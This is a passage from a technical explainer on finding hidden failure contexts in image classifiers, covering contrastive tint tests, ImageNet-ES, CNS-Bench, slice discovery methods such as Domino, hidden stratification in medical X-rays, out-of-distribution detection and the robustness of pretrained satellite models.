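Suppose 3% of the images in use have a tint of strength 1 and the rest have none. Average accuracy would then be

$$0.97\times96\%+0.03\times86\%=95.7\%$$

Average accuracy is 0.3 points lower than with no tint. On a random test set of 9,000 images, the 95% margin of error is about 0.4 points, so nobody would notice the drop. Even if all the tinted images had a tint strength of 1.5, average accuracy would still be 95.3%. The contrastive test easily detects the problem with 500 images because it tints every one.

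### The same pictures under different light

A tester can also change the context physically. Baek and colleagues built the ImageNet-ES dataset by displaying 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen in a dark room and photographing them. They turned two ceiling lamps on and off and varied the camera's light sensitivity (ISO), shutter speed and aperture. Each of the 1,000 test pictures has 27 photographs with manual settings and five with automatic exposure in each lighting condition. The dataset has 202,000 photographs in total.

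Turning the lamps on or off changed the four models' accuracy by only 2.4 to 4.4 points with automatic exposure, but by as much as 18.2 points with manual settings. A screen's own light can also limit the effect of the lamps. For the successor, ImageNet-ES Diverse, Baek, Han and colleagues (*Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, 2025) printed the 1,000 test pictures on A4 PVC sheets and took 192,000 photographs of them under six combinations of lamp brightness.

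The 2025 study tested twelve models on both datasets. These are some of the accuracies with automatic exposure:

| Model | Original pictures | Photographed on a screen | Photographed on paper-sized prints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 86.0% | 32.1% | 17.6% |
| ResNet-50, trained with heavy digital alterations | 87.0% | 53.2% | 36.2% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 88.1% | 62.0% | 33.6% |
| SwinV2-T | 90.6% | 54.1% | 26.5% |
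| SwinV2-B | 91.9% | 60.0% | 30.8% |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.9% | 79.0% | 45.5% |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 62.8% |
| Average of all twelve | 90.7% | 59.8% | 34.2% |

Several models rank differently on the photographs than on the original pictures. SwinV2-T beats EfficientNet-B3 by 2.5 points on the originals but loses by about 7 or 8 points on both sets of photographs. OpenCLIP-h and DINOv2-g are almost tied on the originals, so ordinary accuracy gives little basis for choosing between them, but they are 17 points apart on the prints.

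Model rankings also differ between the two sets of photographs. SwinV2-B beats the second ResNet-50 by about 7 points on the screen and loses to it by about 5 on the prints, although the underlying pictures are the same. So a ranking from one realistic test may not hold in another.

Photographing a screen doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. In the 2024 study, OpenCLIP-h scored 94.7% on the originals and 94.7% on photographs taken with the best of the 27 manual settings. ResNet-50 scored 80.1% with its best setting and 32.2% with automatic exposure. Most of the loss on the screen photographs therefore comes from how the camera was set. (The researchers chose the best setting using the same photographs, so these scores are slightly flattering.)

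*Measurement Plasticity* (Im, Lee and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation. In its experiment, CLIP's accuracy with automatic exposure fell from 87.6% to 49.0% on the screen photographs and 37.7% on the prints. The paper's proposed method takes several photographs at different settings, keeps those whose features are most similar to those of ordinary ImageNet images, and combines their predictions by vote. It reached 87.9% accuracy on the screen photographs and 67.3% on the prints.

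The label check in these datasets has a weakness. Three people reviewed the screen photographs, but they checked that the camera had captured every picture consistently and in the right position. Some photographs taken with extreme settings no longer show the features that identify the subject, so averages over all the manual settings combine avoidable classifier errors with errors on photographs that perhaps nobody could recognise. The experiments also mainly vary exposure, blur and noise, so they offer little direct evidence about colour casts.

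### Increasing a nuisance gradually

Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to build *CNS-Bench*, a benchmark that varies 14 nuisances continuously. Six are kinds of weather or airborne particles, such as snow, fog and dust, and eight are styles, such as cartoon and painting. They generated pictures of 100 ImageNet classes at six strengths from 0 to 2.5 and kept 32,028 pictures at each strength.

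The generator is Stable Diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until a picture emerges. For each combination of class and nuisance, the researchers trained an adapter, a small set of changes to the generator's parameters. With $\theta$ for the original parameters, the generator uses

$$\theta^{*}=\theta+s\,\theta_{\text{adapter}}$$

so increasing $s$ adds more snow, for example. They switched the adapter off for the first quarter of the steps, when the generator settles the overall layout. Starting from the same noise, the generator can then produce roughly the same dog in light snow and in heavy snow.

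They tested more than 40 classifiers. Here is the accuracy of four of them, averaged over the 14 nuisances:

| Model | Strength 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 91% | 89% | 85% | 80% | 72% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 93% | 92% | 89% | 85% | 79% |
| CLIP, large version | 87% | 87% | 86% | 85% | 82% |
| DINOv2, large version | 92% | 92% | 91% | 89% | 86% |

ConvNeXt-B leads CLIP by six points without any nuisance, ties with it at strength 2 and trails by three points at 2.5. The better model depends on how strong the nuisance is in use, which a test at a single strength would not reveal.

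The averages also conceal differences between nuisances. As the painting style grew stronger, a standard vision transformer (a network that divides the image into patches and compares them) went from losing less accuracy than networks of other designs to losing more. With the cartoon style, the networks ranked the same at every strength.

Matched pictures at several strengths also make it possible to find each picture's failure point, the lowest strength at which the classifier gets it wrong:

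$$s_{\text{fail}}=\min\{s:h(x(s))\neq y\}$$

The failures accumulated gradually in snow, but in the cartoon style the classifiers failed on many pictures at about strength 1.5. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that the classifiers may have begun to answer "comic book", which is itself an ImageNet class. Recording the new labels is therefore useful, because "comic book" is a reasonable description of a cartoon.

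In a small user study, participants could clearly identify the nuisance in only 24% of the pictures at strength 1, compared with 84% at strength 2.5. A classifier that does well at strength 1 may therefore have passed a very mild test.

### Are synthetic changes close enough to real ones?

A classifier can learn to cope with digital alterations without becoming better at handling real ones. In 2024, Baek and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 in several ways and tested it on digitally altered pictures and on their screen photographs:

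| Images used for fine-tuning | Digitally altered pictures | Screen photographs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Originals, with cropping and flipping | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| The same, plus simple colour changes | 51.7% | 50.4% |
| The same, plus heavier digital alterations | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| Half originals and half screen photographs, with cropping and flipping | 51.8% | 55.8% |

Training with the heavier alterations raised accuracy on digitally altered pictures by nearly six points and slightly lowered it on the photographs. Only training on real photographs clearly improved accuracy on real photographs. The evidence is mixed, though, because the ready-made ResNet-50 trained with heavy alterations did far better on photographs than the plain ResNet-50. Baek and colleagues list a larger pretraining dataset for the better-performing model, which could explain some of the difference.

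Digital alterations help predict which images will fail. Wei and colleagues gave 44 classifiers 18 digitally altered versions of each picture, and ranked the pictures by the average probability of the correct label. They then compared this ranking with failures on photographs of the same pictures, shown on a screen or printed, under fairly mild conditions. The riskiest fifth of the pictures contained 67% of the failures on the screen and 45% of those on prints. When pictures were ranked by the classifier's confidence in the originals, the riskiest fifth contained 58% and 36%. Most of the predictive value vanished when the researchers gave each picture the score of another picture of the same class, so the scores carry information about individual pictures. Under the harshest print conditions, however, the ranking was little better than chance.

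A synthetic tint can show that a classifier is sensitive to blueness, but the accuracy measured with it needs checking against the real tinted images set aside at the start. Suppose the classifier scores 86% with the synthetic tint and 70% on real tinted images with the same mix of labels. Either the synthetic tint doesn't reproduce something about real haze, or the real images show places that are harder to classify. Testing the classifier on clear pictures of the same places would help to distinguish these explanations. If it does badly on those too, the places are at least part of the problem.

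Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on real photographs of ten kinds of object and tested it on generated snow, rain and fog. Its accuracy stayed at about 95% up to a weather strength of 1.5 and then fell, but it remained above the 68.4% it reached on real photographs in bad weather. They think this is because the real photographs also differ in image quality, size and noise. The generated weather could also be too easy, and the comparison can't rule that out.

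There is better evidence that the generated styles resemble real ones. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on an equal mix of generated and ImageNet pictures raised its accuracy on a separate collection of real artworks and other renditions from 27.3% to 37.6%. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell by about two points.

### When the generator changes the label

Unlike a tint formula, an image generator can turn a saxophone into something else. In trials with snow and the cartoon style, Dünkel and colleagues found that about 29% of the pictures generated at strength 2.5 no longer clearly showed the intended object. Without a filter to remove such pictures, the test would count many reasonable answers as errors.

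The choice of filter also affects the result. A filter based on CLIP alone removed 90% of the pictures that had lost their object, but also 36% of the good ones. Many of those good pictures were hard to classify, so removing them made ResNet-50 look more robust than it was. The researchers' own filter, which also compares each picture with its unaltered version, removed 88% of the bad pictures and 12% of the good ones.

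After filtering, people checked 300 random pictures from the benchmark and found 3 that didn't show the right object. That 1% can't explain ResNet-50's 19-point drop. But bad pictures are probably more common among those at the highest strength, which make up a sixth of the benchmark. If all three came from there, about 6% of the pictures at that strength would be bad, enough to cast doubt on a difference of a point or two between models.

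A filter that screens generated test images should not rely on the kind of classifier the test is meant to examine. Dünkel and colleagues avoided any filter trained on ImageNet for this reason. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* introduces EuroSAT-D, a set of generated satellite images that two models screened for quality and correct content. The paper describes one of these models as a network fine-tuned to classify EuroSAT. If that network misclassifies tinted highways as rivers, it could reject correctly generated images of tinted highways, and the test would lack the images that reveal the fault.

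### Stable answers can be wrong

A classifier that labels every image "forest" has a change rate of zero. In the example with 500 images, the six persistent errors don't change either. So a low change rate is good only if accuracy is also high. A real model can also be more stable than another but less accurate. On CNS-Bench, CLIP lost only 5 points between the lowest and highest strengths, while ConvNeXt-B lost 14, yet ConvNeXt-B was more accurate at every strength below 2 in the table.

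A test with real tinted images is also still needed, because a contrastive test starts from clear ones. If the real tint occurs mainly over, say, winter fields that the classifier would mislabel in any light, adding the tint to clear images might not change its answers at all, but the classifier would still mislabel most real tinted images.

Finally, the test covers only the contexts the tester thinks of. A classifier that passes at every strength of blue tint could still fail under thin cloud or after a change in sensor calibration, and the tint test would not detect this.

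## How can a context that nobody labelled be found?

We can't run a contrastive test without a context to imitate, or a stratified test without a list of groups. Risser and colleagues had no such list for EuroSAT and came across the tint while looking through influential training images. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) compares ways of finding unlabelled groups in X-rays. Hidden stratification means that a label such as "fracture" covers several kinds of case, and a model can do badly on one kind that nobody has labelled separately.

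### Chest drains and other hidden groups

Schema completion means writing a fuller list of subclasses in advance and labelling the test images with them. A radiologist did this for 643 hip fractures. An existing model had found 98.1% of them overall, but only 91.1% of the fractures across the neck of the thigh bone (81 images) and 90.0% of the subtle ones (38 images). About 7 of the roughly 12 fractures it missed were in the neck group, which makes up 13% of the fractures.

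A hidden group can also be common. MURA is a set of limb X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal". Researchers labelled subclasses of these images, and the most common was degenerative joint disease. They measured a model's AUC, the chance that it scores a random abnormal image higher than a random normal one (0.5 is guessing). The AUC was 0.76 for degenerative joint disease and 0.98 for images that show metal hardware. Only 60% of the images with degenerative disease had the label "abnormal", so wrong labels probably explain much of the gap.

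A list of contexts covers only those its author thought of. *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology* (Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues, 2022) names more than two dozen sources of variation in microscope images of tissue, from the patient's ethnicity to uneven lighting and image compression. Groups on a list also overlap, so a gap in accuracy in one may come from another. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* found that in mammograms, architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue, raised the risk of a missed abnormality even after accounting for breast density, race and age.

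Error auditing means looking through a model's mistakes for a pattern. A radiologist did this with a model for detecting pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled the drains and found an AUC of 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without, compared with 0.87 overall. The overall figure looked good because 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test set showed a drain. The model had apparently learned to detect the treatment, so it did worse on untreated patients, who are in the most danger.

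An audit doesn't need a list of contexts, but somebody has to notice the pattern, which is hard when few images share it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues therefore also tried an automatic search with k-means, an algorithm that divides points into $k$ clusters around $k$ centres. They applied it to the model's features for images with the same label, then compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. For pneumothorax, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had a drain, against 84% in the low-error one, a difference that a person looking at both would probably notice. The search failed on MURA, where the two clusters had nearly the same share of images with hardware (29% and 26%) and with degenerative disease (12% and 8%).

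### How Domino searches for a failing group

Slice discovery is a search, usually automatic, for groups with high error that nobody labelled in advance. The groups it returns are called slices. A full search has five steps:

1. Convert each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images.
2. Cluster the images, using the embeddings, the correct labels and the classifier's answers together.
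3. Rank the clusters by error rate.
4. Describe what the images in the worst clusters have in common.
5. Check the description on fresh images.

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that embeds images, clusters them and describes the clusters. For ordinary photographs, it uses embeddings from CLIP, which places images and phrases in the same space, so a photograph of a snowy road lies near the words "snowy road".

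Domino then fits a mixture model, which treats the images as a blend of several slices. Each slice $S_j$ has a share of the images, a bell-shaped region in the embedding space, a mix of correct labels and a mix of classifier answers. The program looks for the slices that maximise

$$\sum_{i}\log\sum_{j}P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,\big[P(y_i\mid S_j)\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)\big]^{\gamma}$$

where $z_i$ is the embedding of image $i$, $y_i$ its correct label and $\hat y_i$ the classifier's answer. It starts with a rough guess at the slices, calculates each image's probability of belonging to each one, recalculates the slices from those probabilities, and repeats. The constant $\gamma$ sets how much labels and answers count compared with appearance.

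Suppose the classifier has labelled a tinted highway "river", and there are two slices with these invented values:

| | Ordinary highways | Tinted highways |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of images | 90% | 10% |
| Density at this image's embedding | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Share that the classifier labels "river" | 2% | 60% |

Every image in both slices is a highway, so the correct label makes no difference. With $\gamma=0$, only appearance counts. The products are $0.9\times0.2=0.18$ and $0.1\times0.6=0.06$, so the image has a 25% chance of belonging to the tinted slice. With $\gamma=1$, the products become 0.0036 and 0.036, and the chance rises to 91%. Real embeddings have many dimensions and their densities differ by much larger factors, which is presumably why later studies set $\gamma$ to 10 or even 50.

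The same image would have only a 12% chance of belonging to the tinted slice if the classifier had labelled it correctly. The slice therefore includes tinted highways that the classifier gets wrong and omits many that it gets right, so its error rate is higher than the error rate on tinted highways in general. For this reason, the fresh images in the last step should be chosen by their appearance or description alone, because using the classifier's answers would select for errors again.

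To describe a slice, Domino averages its embeddings and subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class, so that the answer isn't simply "highway". It then returns the phrase, out of thousands of candidates, whose embedding $t$ gives the largest value of

$$t^{\top}\left(\bar z_{\text{slice}}-\bar z_{\text{class}}\right)$$

### How often the search recovers a planted group

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases in which they had planted the failing group. The data were photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Some groups were rare (1% to 10% of a class, a range that includes EuroSAT's 3%), some depended on a correlation, and some had many wrong labels. Domino found 36% of the groups, while earlier methods found at most 23%. In photographs, Domino ranked the right name or a synonym first on its list of phrases for 35% to 41% of the groups,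 depending on the type of group, and in the top ten for 49% to 57%.

Sorting the images into four groups, by correct label and predicted label, can be enough to find a context that nobody labelled. For planted correlations in photographs, this did better than Domino's clustering.

Two methods from 2026 also describe their slices in words. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, extended Domino to use the written report and technical record that accompany a chest X-ray. Their program then looks for words that appear more often in a slice's reports and records than in those of correctly classified images. When they planted a failure linked to medical devices, the words it found included "tube" and "line". When they planted one on X-rays taken from the side, "lateral" stood out most.

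Precision-at-10 is the share of a slice's ten most typical images that belong to the planted group. With images alone, it was 57% for the devices and 62% for the side views, compared with 47% and 30% among all misclassified images. With only the technical record, it reached 91% for the side views, because the record includes the direction of the X-ray. Satellite pictures also come with a record of the date and the sun's position, which is worth searching too.

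For a planted group with wrong labels, searching the images gave 67%, no better than looking at all the errors. The failing group was 20% of each test set in these experiments, and results improved when Liu and colleagues raised it to 30%. This suggests that results may be worse for a context that affects only 3% of images.

Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, use a classifier that first predicts a list of concepts, such as "lake background" or "medium size", and then predicts the label from those. The program clusters the misclassified images by their predicted concepts and names the concepts that best explain each cluster. Here is its precision-at-10 beside that of three other methods, one of which, *HiBug2* (2025), checks accuracy on combinations of named attributes:

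| Dataset | k-means | HiBug2 | Domino | CB-SLICE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 9% | 25% | 62% | 83% |
| CelebA | 12% | 40% | 64% | 84% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors) | 15% | 50% | 86% | 91% |
| MNIST-Sum (pairs of digits) | 8% | 50% | 41% | 100% |

The ten most typical images can make the whole slice look better than it is. On Waterbirds, only 24% of all the images in Domino's matching slices belonged to the planted groups, compared with 76% for CB-SLICE.

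CB-SLICE has two advantages on these datasets that it might not have elsewhere. It clusters only misclassified images, and many of those should come from the planted groups. More importantly, somebody had already labelled the attributes behind the planted failures. The concepts for Waterbirds included the background, and those for MNIST-Sum included the colour red. To find EuroSAT's tint this way, somebody would first have to add "blue tint" to the list of concepts, and a stratified test would then be enough to find the failure.

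The method can still find unexpected combinations of listed concepts. One slice of the data contained landbirds that the classifier had mistaken for waterbirds because it predicted "medium size". About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset are waterbirds. The background alone didn't explain these errors, since the classifier was right on about 80% of landbirds on water.

All these scores compare a planted group with the slice that matches it best. Someone who doesn't know the group in advance has to pick that slice out from the others. *GH-ESD* (2025) also criticises the usual benchmarks, including Waterbirds and CelebA, for relying on simplified spurious correlations.

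### Groups that nobody planted

In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tried Domino on medical images without planting a failure. They left out the correct labels so that the method could also sort unlabelled images during deployment. They fitted 15 slices on validation images, then measured accuracy in each slice on separate test images.

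On chest X-rays, the search repeatedly found slices with less than 60% accuracy, although most slices had around 90%. Sorting the same images by 20 recorded attributes, such as age, sex and other illnesses, revealed no group with accuracy that low. On photographs of skin lesions, one slice had 5% accuracy. It contained 721 benign lesions and 17 malignant ones, so the classifier must have classified at least 684 benign lesions as malignant.

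The 5% figure is less surprising given that the clustering uses the classifier's answers and, with $\gamma=50$, weights them heavily. If a slice simply gathered the lesions that the classifier had called malignant, its accuracy would be the share that really were malignant, 17 out of 738, or 2.3%. Using separate test images doesn't prevent this, because the program uses the classifier's answers to sort them too. Bissoto and colleagues found that the skin slices matched visible features such as colour and size, so the lesions in a slice have more in common than the classifier's answers. But to establish that a certain look causes the errors, somebody would have to choose new lesions by that look alone and measure accuracy on them.

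A preliminary experiment with artificial marks on X-rays is more convincing, because the true groups were known. Two kinds of mark were misleadingly linked to the diagnosis. Sorting the X-rays by one kind did not reveal the much larger accuracy gap caused by the other. Without labels for either mark, Domino found slices whose accuracy matched that of the hidden groups.

### Can people predict new errors from a slice?

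A slice is useful only if someone can use it to predict where the model will fail next. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested this with 15 computer science students. Each student saw 12 sets of 20 photographs containing an object such as a train or broccoli, with marks on the photographs in which a network had missed the object. The sets came from Domino, another algorithm called PlaneSpot, or a random sample of errors. For each set, the student described a group of photographs on which the network did badly.

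The researchers then looked for up to 40 photographs matching each description and measured the network's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than on the object in general. They could check 136 of the 180 descriptions:

| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
| --- | --- |
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

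Only Domino's lead over random errors was statistically significant. So the slices help, but more than a quarter of the descriptions based on Domino's slices were wrong, and collecting new training images because of those descriptions would have wasted effort.

Students' descriptions were no more reliable when a slice looked consistent. When a description fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs, it was correct 60% of the time, about the same as for all slices from the two algorithms (61%). Johnson and colleagues think this is because the algorithms look for errors. A slice could consist entirely of trains in snow that the network failed to recognise, even though it recognises most other trains in snow. Students also often disagreed, with all three who looked at a slice giving equivalent descriptions for only 25% of slices.

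Newer tools give people more help with the wording. In *VISLIX* (2025), language models summarise each slice, and users can search for further images in ordinary words. There is less evidence that such help leads to correct predictions. *HiBug2* reports that all four practitioners preferred it to its predecessor, but their preference does not show whether their conclusions were right.

### Flagging unfamiliar images in use

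Another approach is to leave the groups unnamed and flag any incoming image that looks unlike the training data. This is called out-of-distribution detection. The simplest detector uses the classifier's highest probability for any label,

$$\text{score}(x)=\max_k\,p_k(x)$$

and flags images with a low score. It needs no correct labels, so it can run while the classifier is in use. But a classifier that takes blueness as strong evidence of water may be very confident that a tinted road is a river, and then the detector won't flag it.

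Ekim and colleagues built TARDIS, which detects unfamiliar satellite images using the network's internal features instead of its answers. It pools the features of familiar and new images and divides them into many clusters. If familiar images make up less than a set share of a cluster, usually 10%, TARDIS marks the new images in it as unfamiliar. It then trains a simple classifier on these provisional labels to classify later images.

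This method can also detect when a rare context has become common. Suppose there are 500 familiar images, 15 of them tinted, and 1,200 new ones (the numbers of tinted images are invented). If 36 of the new images are tinted, the same 3% as before, familiar images make up 29% of the tinted images, and the program would mark few of them as unfamiliar. If haze has tinted 400 of the new images, the familiar share is under 4%, and the program would mark most of the tinted images as unfamiliar.

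In one test on EuroSAT, the familiar images came from western Europe and the new ones from eastern Europe. TARDIS separated them with an AUC of 0.89, close to the 0.91 of a detector trained with the images' true origins. But to catch 95% of the eastern images, it would have to wrongly flag about 37% of the western ones. In other tests, the researchers withheld one class from training and treated it as new. TARDIS recognised sea and lake images as unfamiliar perfectly, but highways hardly better than chance (AUC 0.56).

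They also ran it on a network that outlines farm fields, using images from around the world. The method flagged many deserts and polar regions, which look very different from the farmland in the training data. Ekim and colleagues estimate that one graphics processor could map the doubtful areas of mainland Africa in under four hours.

A classifier can label an unfamiliar image correctly. Ekim and colleagues compared the detector's scores with the field network's accuracy in 21 countries and regions, and found that a summary of the scores accounted for only 16% of the variation in accuracy. The detector is therefore more useful for choosing where to collect and label test images than for estimating the number of errors.

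Changes in lighting are particularly difficult for detectors. Baek and colleagues tested several on ImageNet-ES, a set of photographs they took of a screen under different lamps and camera settings. The detectors clearly separated ordinary pictures from pictures of unfamiliar subjects, but their scores for the screen photographs spread across both ranges. This spread is reasonable in itself, because the classifier still recognised many of those photographs and failed on others, but it doesn't show whether the detectors flag the failures.

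On that measure, the simple highest-probability score did better than the two most recent detectors tested, ViM and ASH. ViM was the best at spotting unfamiliar subjects, but it tended to accept photographs taken with the settings on which the classifier did worst. Researchers had developed these detectors mainly to recognise new kinds of object, and improving at that seems to have made them worse at recognising familiar objects in bad light.

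### Lost colour, lucky clusters and missing snow

No search can separate tinted images from the rest if the embedding has discarded the tint. A classifier's own late features are a risky choice of embedding, because training mainly preserves information that predicts the label. In the tests with trained classifiers on photographs, Domino's precision was nearly 15 points lower with the classifier's own features than with CLIP's. The gap was much smaller for planted correlations, where the classifier has to keep the misleading feature to use it.

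Ekim and colleagues found a similar loss when they compared layers on the split between western and eastern Europe. The false-alarm rate was 9% with features from layer 48 of 217 and 77% with those from layer 211. The 9% is probably too favourable, because the rate for the same split averaged 32% in their main results, even with the true origins. The simplest precaution against losing a tint is to add plain colour measurements, such as average hue and brightness, to the embedding. Risser and colleagues isolated the tinted images using colour alone.

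Small clusters can also look bad by chance, and a search that makes many clusters will usually find a few of these. CB-SLICE therefore gives small slices a lower priority by multiplying each slice's score by $1-e^{-N/\tau}$, where $N$ is the size of the slice and $\tau$ is a constant the user chooses. This reduces false leads, but only new images can show whether a particular lead is real.

A search can't find a context that is missing from the data. Helber and colleagues removed images full of snow and ice from EuroSAT, so clustering the dataset can't reveal how a classifier handles a snow-covered highway. A detector might flag the first snowy images after the classifier is deployed, but somebody would still have to label some of them to find out whether the classifier gets them wrong.

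## Do large pretrained models still fail this way?

Some large pretrained models, which are trained on broad data before being adapted to a particular task, lose almost no accuracy in haze, while others lose more than half of it. Their broad training might help them handle rare contexts better than the networks in most of the experiments so far. For example, EuroSAT contains no snow-covered highways, but a model pretrained on a vast collection of web images was probably trained on many.

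Training on captions might also help. A land-use dataset gives each image one of ten labels, so a network can score well by treating blue as a sign of water. CLIP learned from captions, which can mention the weather as well as the subject. Training a model to match one picture with "a road in fog" and another with "a road at noon" could lead it to represent the road and the fog separately.

But a context can be just as rare in a bigger collection. If tinted images are still 3% of the total, they have just as little initial influence on training, although there are many more of them. Some contexts, such as a wrong white balance, may be even rarer on the web than in the world. Adapting the model to its task, which is usually necessary, can also undo some of what pretraining achieved.

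### Satellite models in haze

In *REOBench*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested pretrained models for overhead images under twelve corruptions (synthetic changes to the image), each at five strengths. Three of them, haze, cloud and altered brightness, imitate changes in atmosphere and light. The others imitate sensor faults, such as blur and noise, or rotate, rescale or shift the image.

The models come from three families. Masked image models learn by filling in hidden parts of images. Contrastive models learn as CLIP did, by matching images with captions. Models in the third family connect an image network to a language model and answer questions in words. To test scene classification, Li and colleagues added a new final layer to most models in the first two families and trained it on labelled scenes. The language-based models answered without that training.

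| Model | Family | No corruption | Haze | Motion blur | Average of all twelve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SatMAE | Masked | 72.1% | 28.3% | 63.9% | 59.9% |
| SatMAE++ | Masked | 91.4% | 62.6% | 29.4% | 67.5% |
| RemoteCLIP, smaller | Contrastive | 96.9% | 87.5% | 63.8% | 89.0% |
| RemoteCLIP, larger | Contrastive | 95.5% | 93.4% | 74.5% | 90.3% |
| GeoRSCLIP, larger | Contrastive | 97.4% | 96.0% | 71.0% | 91.8% |
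| SkySenseGPT | Language-based | 87.4% | 87.7% | 63.1% | 82.7% |

The larger GeoRSCLIP loses 1.4 points of accuracy in haze, while SatMAE loses 44. Accuracy on clear images doesn't reliably predict which of two similar models will do better in haze. The smaller RemoteCLIP beats the larger one by 1.4 points on clear images but trails it by 5.9 in haze.

The average over the twelve corruptions can be just as misleading as an average over images. SatMAE has the smallest average loss among the masked models, 12 points, so someone choosing a masked model by that average would pick it. Yet it loses more accuracy to haze than any other model in the comparison. Similarly, GeoRSCLIP averages 91.8% but scores only 71.0% on motion blur.

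The problem would be even harder to see in a user's own average. If 3% of the images were hazy and the rest clear, SatMAE++ would score 90.5%, less than a percentage point below its score on clear images alone.

Li and colleagues suggest that matching images with text teaches a network about the overall content of a scene, while filling in hidden parts of images makes it depend on local details. This is plausible, but the models also differ in size and training data, so the comparison can't show which difference is responsible. The advantage of learning from text depends on the task. When the models had to label every pixel, haze lowered the smaller RemoteCLIP's mean intersection over union from 0.50 to 0.37. The score of Scale-MAE, which learned by filling in hidden parts, fell only from 0.69 to 0.64.

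The haze in these tests is synthetic, and Li and colleagues describe its main effect as a loss of contrast. A model that classifies these hazy images well could still do poorly on images with a blue colour cast.

### Why would a forest look like water?

Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026), in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, found some odd links between forest and water when they used CLIP to classify EuroSAT. Their classifiers work in two steps. CLIP first compares the image with each of 100 phrases, such as "tall trees with canopies". If $u$ is the image's embedding and $v$ the phrase's, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

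$$z=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

A second model then predicts the label from about five phrases per class. One version adds up weighted scores, while the other lets the effect of each score follow a curve. Their accuracies were 83.0% and 86.4%, respectively, with every class counting equally.

A high score for "aquatic wildlife and marine habitats" made the label "forest" more likely in the weighted version, as did a high score for swimming and boating in the curved version. Bénard and colleagues think CLIP may associate forests with water because forests look blue-green from above.

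They didn't test this explanation, and there are others. At 10 metres per pixel, a forest and a lake can both look like a dark surface with little texture, so they may share more than colour. Colour also doesn't easily explain why the weighted version counted "streetlights and road signs" as evidence for "sea or lake". The curved version counted ponds *against* forest, so it didn't use water consistently.

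It would be more informative to make the forest images slightly less blue and see whether CLIP's scores for the water phrases fell. If they did, a blue tint could also raise those scores on a pasture, and these classifiers might then label the pasture "forest".

The link doesn't necessarily cause errors on EuroSAT as it stands. Like other shortcuts, it may even raise the average.

### What fine-tuning CLIP adds and removes

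CLIP needs adapting before it is much use on some satellite tasks. Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, fine-tuned several versions of it on FMoW-WILDS, the land-use dataset with large gaps between regions, and separately on ImageNet. They then tested each model on images that differed from its training data. These are the results for the largest version:

| Test images | Original CLIP | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with their penalties |
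| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FMoW-WILDS, shifted images | 28.1% | 66.3% | 67.3% |
| ImageNet, newly collected photographs | 69.9% | 76.8% | 78.3% |
| ImageNet, artworks and other renditions | 87.9% | 80.2% | 86.6% |
| ImageNet, photographs selected to be difficult | 70.8% | 56.0% | 69.5% |
| ImageNet, sketches | 59.6% | 56.8% | 62.6% |

Fine-tuning more than doubled CLIP's accuracy on the satellite images, where it was so low to begin with that there was little robustness to lose. CLIP started with much higher accuracy on ImageNet, and fine-tuning lowered its average over the four shifted sets from 72.0% to 67.4%. Within that average, accuracy rose by 7 points on new photographs and fell by 15 on difficult ones.

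To limit the damage, Yuan and colleagues add two penalties to the usual loss:

$$L=L_{\text{labels}}+\lambda_1\,\text{avg}\,\lVert g(x')-g_0(x')\rVert^2+\lambda_2\,\text{avg}\,D\big(g(x),\,g(x')\big)$$

Here $x$ is a training image, $x'$ is a randomly altered copy of it, and "avg" means the average over the training images. The original network is $g_0$, the network in training is $g$, and the constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the penalties. The first penalty grows when the output of $g$ on an altered image moves away from that of $g_0$. The second grows when altering an image changes the predictions of $g$. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are.

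Adding both penalties recovered most of what ordinary fine-tuning had lost, though the model still did slightly worse than the original CLIP on renditions and difficult photographs. On FMoW-WILDS the penalties added only one point, so ordinary fine-tuning produced nearly all of the improvement.

The network that Koh and colleagues trained the ordinary way scored 53.0% on later FMoW-WILDS images, so 66% or 67% looks like real progress. The comparison is rough, because Yuan and colleagues describe a different and larger test set. Their figures are also averages over all the shifted images, so we can't tell from them whether accuracy rose as much in Africa as elsewhere. *Proposal2Adapter*, which also starts from CLIP, was still 12.5 points less accurate in its worst region than overall.

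### The same X-ray in six colour schemes

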